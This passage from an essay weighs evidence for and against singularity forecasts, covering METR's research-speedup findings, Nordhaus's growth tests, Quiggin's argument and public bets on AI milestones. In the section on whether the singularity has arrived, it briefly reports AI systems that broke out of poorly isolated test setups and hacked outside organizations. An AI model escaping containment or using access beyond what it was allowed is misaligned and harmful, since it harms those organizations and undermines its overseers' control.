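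METR estimated how fast Anthropic's test scores are rising and how much AI contributes to the rise, whereas Naam's data show the longest tasks that OpenAI's and Google's AI can complete reliably. Without comparable data from Anthropic, nobody outside the company can tell whether its AI does better on real work.

Both could be right, because AI that is reliable only on short tasks can still save a lot of time. Suppose a researcher divides an eight-hour job into 30 tasks of 16 minutes and gives them all to an AI that succeeds 80% of the time. Checking the results takes three minutes each, or 90 minutes in total. Redoing the six failures by hand takes another 96 minutes. The job takes 186 minutes instead of 480, so the researcher works about 2.6 times as fast.

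This is similar to what METR found at Anthropic, where AI mostly speeds up research as an assistant. It can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers told METR of "signs of life". OpenAI's data look similar. In September, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", but Help Net Security reported that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. Naam's figures are therefore stronger evidence against the idea that AI can already run research alone than against METR's claim that it speeds research up.

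### Will the pace keep rising?

If Anthropic's pace stays at twice the old rate, the next two years will bring four years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the pace doubles again each year, they will bring twelve years' worth. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But METR's data show only one clear change of pace so far, which could be a single step or the start of compounding.

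Tom Davidson, who devised the rule for estimating the chance of AGI from past failures, makes a similar distinction. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says that METR's study strongly increased his belief that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately increased his belief that an intelligence explosion will follow. He divides the feedback loop into three stages:

1. More capable AI does more research work.
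2. More research work increases the total research effort, which also depends on computing power.
3. More research effort produces more capable AI.

Davidson thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in the ECI greatly increased the work AI can do. He also thinks the third is somewhat stronger, because methods such as reinforcement learning made progress easier. He argues that people who doubt AI's contribution to the speed-up should instead become more confident that the third stage is strong, since something must explain the faster progress. But that follows only if inputs from outside the loop didn't grow faster. If Imas and Garicano are right about spending, progress could have sped up without any of the three stages being stronger than Davidson had thought.

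Davidson changed his mind least about the second stage. Some economists had expected a shortage of computing power for experiments to prevent much acceleration, and he thinks a doubling of the pace rules out the strongest versions of that view. METR also found no sign of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Davidson thinks the most plausible bottlenecks were always later ones. The researcher with 30 short tasks would face one of these. Even if the AI stopped making mistakes, checking its work would take 90 minutes, so the researcher could never work more than 5.3 times as fast. There would be little sign of that limit in the first improvement, to 2.6 times.

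## What would each side accept as evidence against it?

METR and Davidson look for acceleration inside AI companies, but faster research alone would not persuade many critics, who want to see effects on growth, jobs and daily life. Advocates more often cite test scores. Someone who accepts only one kind of evidence can go for years without seeing anything they would count against their view.

The political commentator Richard Hanania described this split in November 2026, distinguishing the prediction that AI will improve very fast from the prediction that it will transform the world. He thinks the first has clearly been right, which makes the lack of disruption more puzzling. "Where is the growth? The job loss?" he asked. In a follow-up, he wrote that people who consider AI a normal technology prefer market indicators. One of his critics, who writes as Mouthy Infidel, had answered him with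 capability trends, including METR's time horizons and the ECI.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and expect the transformation it brings to take decades, however fast test scores rise. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and getting people and organizations to adopt them, and they argue that each step has its own speed limit. A hospital, for example, has to test a new tool, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Higher test scores alone therefore can't count against their view, but a sudden jump in economic growth would.

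Critics share the economic standard with at least one supporter, whose IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, predicts that machines with human-level intelligence could change the economy more dramatically than the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus made this standard measurable in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) by defining a singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year, fast enough to double the economy in less than four years.

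He argued that cheap computing leads there only if businesses can easily use it in place of other inputs, especially workers. Otherwise, the work that still needs people holds growth back, and better computers eventually make little difference. In his example, reducing an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles the number of flights per pilot, but reducing it to zero means the supply of pilots no longer limits the number of flights.

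Economists measure how easily businesses can switch between inputs by the elasticity of substitution. If it is 1.25, a 10% fall in the price of capital relative to labour leads businesses to use about 12.5% more capital per worker. Capital's share of income then rises as capital gets cheaper. In Nordhaus's model, this share determines how much the improving technology adds to growth:

growth of output = α × growth of effective capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour

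α is capital's share of income, and effective capital measures both the quantity and quality of capital. If the elasticity is above 1, α keeps rising, which gives the fast-growing input increasing weight. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. If the elasticity is below 1, α falls towards zero and growth per person stops.

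Nordhaus checked six signs of this process in American data that ended between 2012 and 2015:

| Test | What it shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1 | Whether businesses can easily replace workers | Ambiguous: close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | Whether the same inputs produce more and more | Negative: growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014 |
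| Capital's share of income is rising | Whether machines are replacing labour as the main source of income | Weakly positive: up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Whether better machines are piling up | Negative: the ratio fell slowly |
| Computers, software and similar assets are a rising share of capital | Whether information technology is taking over | Weakly positive, but more than a century from dominance |
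| Productivity is rising quickly outside information technology | Whether official figures hide the benefits of computing | Negative |

Two of the six tests were therefore weakly positive, three were negative and one was ambiguous. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Overcoming Bias, counts four as rejected. Nordhaus also examined whether consumers were spending a larger share of their money on goods that are rapidly getting cheaper, which could speed up growth. In data on 89 categories of spending since 1929, they had shifted slightly away from such goods.

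Slow economic growth is better evidence against the route to a singularity that Nordhaus simulated than the slow rise in capital's share of income. He calculated that at its recent pace of 0.47 points a year, the share would reach 80%, the level at which growth takes off in his simulation, in about 2100. But the share could rise almost as slowly in the early years of such a singularity. Suppose capital receives 40% of income, effective capital grows by 13% a year, the number of workers stays constant, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1.25. The share would rise by only about 0.6 points in the first year, but output would already be growing by about 5% a year (0.40 × 13%), far faster than the American economy grew over the period he measured.

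An intelligence explosion might not follow Nordhaus's model, in which growth accelerates even though technology improves at a constant rate. Good expected the improvement itself to speed up, which could begin in a few companies too small to affect national figures. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, readers accept slow productivity growth as some evidence against an early singularity, but object that Nordhaus relies on a short run of data and a very specific model. The version of his paper they discuss also tests whether wage growth and the fall in capital goods prices are accelerating, and finds that neither is.

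Nordhaus (2021) published a revised version in a journal. In its introduction, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reprints, he calls the conclusion tentative and presents the tests as a way to get early warning. The tests will be useful for that only if someone keeps repeating them.

### What do later growth figures show?

More recent figures cover only economic growth. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares them with Kurzweil's 2001 claim that the economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year and that the underlying growth rate would keep rising. Between 2002 and 2024, growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. It also exceeded 3.5% in two quarters of 2025, but such rates were common in the twentieth century.

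In his 2024 book, Kurzweil acknowledged the weak productivity figures but blamed how economists measure output. Many digital products are free, so official statistics leave out most of their value. He estimated that social media give Americans over $1 trillion of benefit a year while adding only $36.1 billion in advertising revenue to output.

Even if his estimate is right, it is too small to fill the gap. American output was about $21 trillion in 2019. If the whole $1 trillion had appeared over the previous fifteen years, it would have added about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, raising it from roughly 2% to 2.3%. Nordhaus's sixth test also suggests that the hidden gains are not large, because businesses use much of the output of information technology to make other things, and large gains should have shown up as higher productivity in other industries.

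If AI creates enormous value that never appears in measured output, as Kurzweil replies, then measured growth can't be evidence for or against his economic forecast, and he would need to name another measure. FAI suggests that some of this hidden value would appear in measured output if companies learned to charge each customer what a service is worth to them, which people could check.

To estimate how fast growth would have to be to count as evidence, FAI also fitted a simple statistical model to American growth since late 2020. A single quarter of growth at an annual rate of 10% would fall outside the model's 99% range, while a quarter at 5% would not. An OpenAI employee who writes as Roon has predicted growth above 5% in 2027. Even if he is right, the result could be hard to tell from an ordinary good year. Elon Musk made the much riskier prediction of double-digit growth within 12 to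 18 months, or by about mid-2027. If that happened, people would still have to rule out a rebound from a crisis, and the model rests on only about five years of data.

### Quiggin's knife-edge

In 2005, the Australian economist John Quiggin asked what the cheap computing Kurzweil forecast would do to the economy. He set out his argument in *The singularity and the knife-edge* and developed it in *Singularity draft review*, both published that year. He republished the review in 2012, as *Singularity review repost*, and again in October 2026.

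His answer depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which people buy more computing when its price falls by 1%. If it has a constant value ε, total spending on computing is proportional to

price^(1 − ε)

If the price halves ten times, spending rises to 5.7 times its old level when ε is 1.25 and falls to 18% of that level when ε is 0.75. Spending stays the same only if ε is exactly 1.

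In the first case, computing takes over more and more of the economy, and each new industry starts improving at the pace of Moore's law. Quiggin's example was communications, where he thought annual technical progress had jumped from 4 or 5% to 70% around 1990. In the second case, computing becomes almost free and the rest of the economy carries on as before. Steady growth of around 3% requires a value very close to 1, so he called it a knife-edge.

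Quiggin judged the actual value to be slightly above 1. He suspected something might hold it there, because for problems such as weather forecasting, each equal improvement takes many times more computing than the last. The scaling laws for language models have a similar shape. He was not convinced that the singularity was near, but unlike most of Kurzweil's critics, he refused to rule out unprecedented growth.

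His argument gives both sides evidence to look for before growth changes. If spending on computing keeps rising as a share of the economy while the price of computing falls, that is evidence for the faster outcome. The rapid growth in AI companies' revenue fits this pattern so far. But people also spend more when a product gets better, and that increase in spending would not continue if the product stopped improving.

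### How long can the economic effects lag?

Advocates usually reply that economic effects come later than the technology. For example, Quiggin wrote in his review that he had waited six weeks for Kurzweil's book to arrive from the United States, about as long as a steamship would have taken in his great-grandfather's time. A reader pointed out that the technology to send a book instantly already existed and that publishing contracts had caused the delay.

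This reply has some historical support. FAI notes that the computers of the 1970s and 1980s had little visible effect on growth until the 1990s at the earliest. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a longer delay for electricity, which barely affected productivity figures for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Four years of small effects since ChatGPT's release in 2022 are therefore not unusual.

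But the reply gets weaker with every year that passes without clear effects. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that existing kinds of AI will transform the economy. They also think that, if this happens, the chance of seeing clear effects is 10% within four years, 50% within ten and 90% within twenty. If no clear effects appear, they should lower their 50% estimate to 47% after four years, 33% after ten and 9% after twenty. An advocate who never lowers the estimate must be assuming an unlimited lag.

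The starting point of the lag also matters. A test score shows that AI can answer questions that resemble a job, but Naam's data suggest that AI is reliable only on much shorter pieces of real work. The count should start when AI can do the job itself. Advocates need to say in advance how they would recognize that moment. Otherwise, they can restart the count with each new model.

This reply suits some versions of the thesis better than others. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2027 can't appeal to a forty-year lag like electricity's, because superintelligent machines should be able to redesign factories and office procedures much faster than people did. A few years of ordinary growth after machines surpassed people would be strong evidence against this version. Someone who accepts a lag of several decades has moved close to Narayanan and Kapoor's position.

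Hanania's market indicators have limits too. Output and employment measure what has already happened, so they would give little warning of a sudden change. Share prices are more forward-looking, but they reflect what investors believe. Critics who rely on markets also have to count evidence against their view, including how much customers already pay for AI.

### What makes a bet informative?

A bet makes both sides name an observation before they see it. It tells outsiders most when the parties have agreed on judges, the terms leave little room for argument, and the two views give clearly different chances of the outcome. Three proposals by critics and advocates meet these conditions to different degrees:

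| Proposal | Deadline | What AI has to do | Stakes | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002 | End of 2029 | Pass as human in long text conversations | $10,000 | Undecided |
| Marcus's challenge to Musk, 2022 | 2029 | At least three of five tasks | Marcus offered $100,000 | Musk did not accept |
| Marcus and Brundage, 2024 | End of 2027 | At least eight of ten tasks | Marcus would give $2,000 to charity, Brundage $20,000 | Undecided; Marcus counts two tasks at most |

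Mitchell Kapor's bet with Kurzweil has the clearest terms. According to *Enthusiasts and Skeptics Debate Artificial Intelligence*, a magazine article from about 2014, three judges will each spend eight hours exchanging text messages with three people and one computer. The computer must convince two of the judges that it is human, and all three judges' combined ratings must rank it as more human than two of the three people. Kapor told the magazine that he would double or triple the stake.

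When the bet was made in 2002, few people who rejected the singularity expected a computer to hold such a conversation by 2029, so a pass would have greatly strengthened the case for the thesis. Large language models have since made a pass more likely whether or not the thesis is true, so it would now be much weaker evidence. Kurzweil would still deserve credit for taking the riskier side.

Marcus's 2022 challenge answered Musk, who had said he would be surprised if there were no AGI by 2029. Marcus named five tasks:

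- follow a film and explain what is happening
- answer questions about a novel
- cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description
- convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Marcus's tasks are much more specific than "AGI", and he deserves credit for saying what would show he was wrong. But Musk never accepted the bet, so they have no agreed judges, and nobody can infer much about Musk's beliefs from his silence.

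Marcus did reach an agreement with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on ten tasks for AI, including writing legal briefs without inventing cases, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries. A panel of judges will decide, which matters because people can easily disagree about what counts as Oscar-calibre. In summer 2026, Marcus wrote in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that AI could do at most two of the tasks, but he has a stake in the result.

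The bet would provide stronger evidence if Brundage won than if he lost. If AI can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, that will count heavily against Marcus's expectation that AI will remain far from the best human abilities this decade. If it can do only seven, Brundage will lose, but AI will still have advanced enormously, and many advocates expected AGI later than 2027. If only the money mattered to him, Brundage should have accepted these odds only if he thought he had a better than 91% chance of winning. A loss would therefore be stronger evidence that he was overconfident than that the thesis is wrong. But the money goes to charity, so the stakes are an imperfect guide to what either man believes.

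### Has the singularity already arrived?

When the singularity is loosely defined, people can claim it has arrived without winning any bet. In May 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". That summer, Musk and then Altman said it had arrived, as The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports. Musk pointed to AI systems that had hacked outside organizations and solved open mathematics problems, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*.

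Marcus objected that none of them had defined "singularity", and tried several definitions himself. If it means technological growth beyond human control, he argued, people can still switch the systems off. If it means people merging with AI through brain implants, that has not happened. If it means a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual task, as Good imagined, current AI is nowhere near it.

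His first answer is weaker than the others, because a company may be able to switch off a system but unwilling to do it. Marcus also cites companies that are hiring again after cutting staff. This is reasonable evidence against claims that AI has already replaced most workers but has little bearing on whether AI is improving itself.

Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that the hacks resulted from badly isolated test systems rather than superintelligence. Poor isolation can explain how the systems got out, but not how they had the skill to break into other organizations. The incidents are therefore evidence of growing ability, but not of a singularity.

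Hassabis's foothills metaphor is more modest than Musk's claim but even harder to check, since nobody knows how far the foothills extend. Bostrom, like Kurzweil, compares the singularity to a black hole's event horizon, and adds that a falling person could cross it without noticing. If he is right, nobody can settle a claim that the singularity has arrived at the time the claim is made.

Advocates who accept Musk's claim that the singularity arrived in 2026 can count it as a successful forecast. But they would lose most of what made the forecast interesting, because they would have to accept that a singularity is compatible with ordinary economic growth and with people still running the AI companies. Kurzweil's date of 2045 would also be nineteen years too late.

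Critics can protect their views in the same way. The Week quotes the professors Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, who say there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". They may be right, but then no result could show whether AI had surpassed human intelligence overall. Someone who takes this position has to make predictions about particular abilities or effects.

The writer Freddie deBoer asks for changes in the physical world. In *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring*, he replies to an essay whose author says the singularity is already here and mentions looking at 3D images of her unborn children on her phone. He grants that such scans are impressive, but argues that "bits are easy, atoms are hard". It is fair to ask anyone who claims that life has already changed beyond recognition to point to physical changes. But deBoer would have to say which changes would be enough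 before this could serve as a test of later forecasts.

### When may a critic raise the bar?

Critics have often asked for more after a machine passed a test. In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that within about fifty years a computer would fool at least 30% of average questioners into thinking it was human after five minutes of conversation. In 2014, a chatbot fooled 10 of 30 judges, just above his threshold, but few researchers thought the chatbot was intelligent. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Live Science that Turing's test measures human gullibility, and called it "a bit of a moving benchmark" because people become harder to convince.

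A critic who demands a harder test after a machine passes one is blaming an auxiliary assumption, just as an advocate does when a forecast misses its date. The critic's assumption was that only an intelligent machine could pass. In 2014, people had good independent reasons to reject it. The chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave it an excuse for poor English and gaps in its knowledge, and the judges had only five minutes to see through it. The harder rules of Kapor's bet also dated from 2002, so nobody had devised them to dismiss this result.

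In 2002, Kapor said he could imagine a machine winning *Jeopardy!* but could not imagine when one would be fluent in the full range of human experience, so he could fairly keep his bet when Watson won in 2011. He also admitted that computers had done something people had not anticipated. Critics should make this sort of concession after a surprise, even if their main claim survives.

Critics who used a low score on ARC-AGI, a test of learning unfamiliar tasks, as evidence that AI lacked general intelligence should count later high scores as evidence against that view. Live Science reported that on 24 July 2026 the best AI system scored 30.2% on the test, while people score close to 100%. By 3 September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had given GPT-6 Astra 62.7% on its standard set-up. The score was 99.9% with software features that OpenAI had designed to help the model manage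 long tasks. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, which is reasonable, since a system can master one kind of puzzle and fail at other work.

A critic is justified in setting a harder test when separate evidence shows that the old one did not measure the ability it was supposed to measure. The critic should also settle on the new test before AI systems attempt it and say what passing would show. A critic who repeatedly replaces tests that AI systems have passed, without becoming any less confident, is doing the same thing as an advocate who keeps postponing the predicted date.

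Few people on either side have said exactly what would change their minds, but their positions imply different expectations. This table compares a fast version of the singularity thesis with the normal-technology view.

| Observation | Fast singularity | Normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| American economic growth in the early 2030s | Above 10% a year without a preceding slump | Close to the range of recent decades |
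| Capital's share of income | Rises by several percentage points within a few years | Changes slowly, by about half a point a year or less |
| AI progress after spending on computing stops accelerating | Keeps speeding up because AI does more of the research | Levels off or slows down |
| Time from AI doing a job reliably to most employers using it | Shrinks to a year or two | Often remains a decade or more |
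| A computer wins Kurzweil's bet by the end of 2029 | Likely | Also possible, so a win would be weak evidence |
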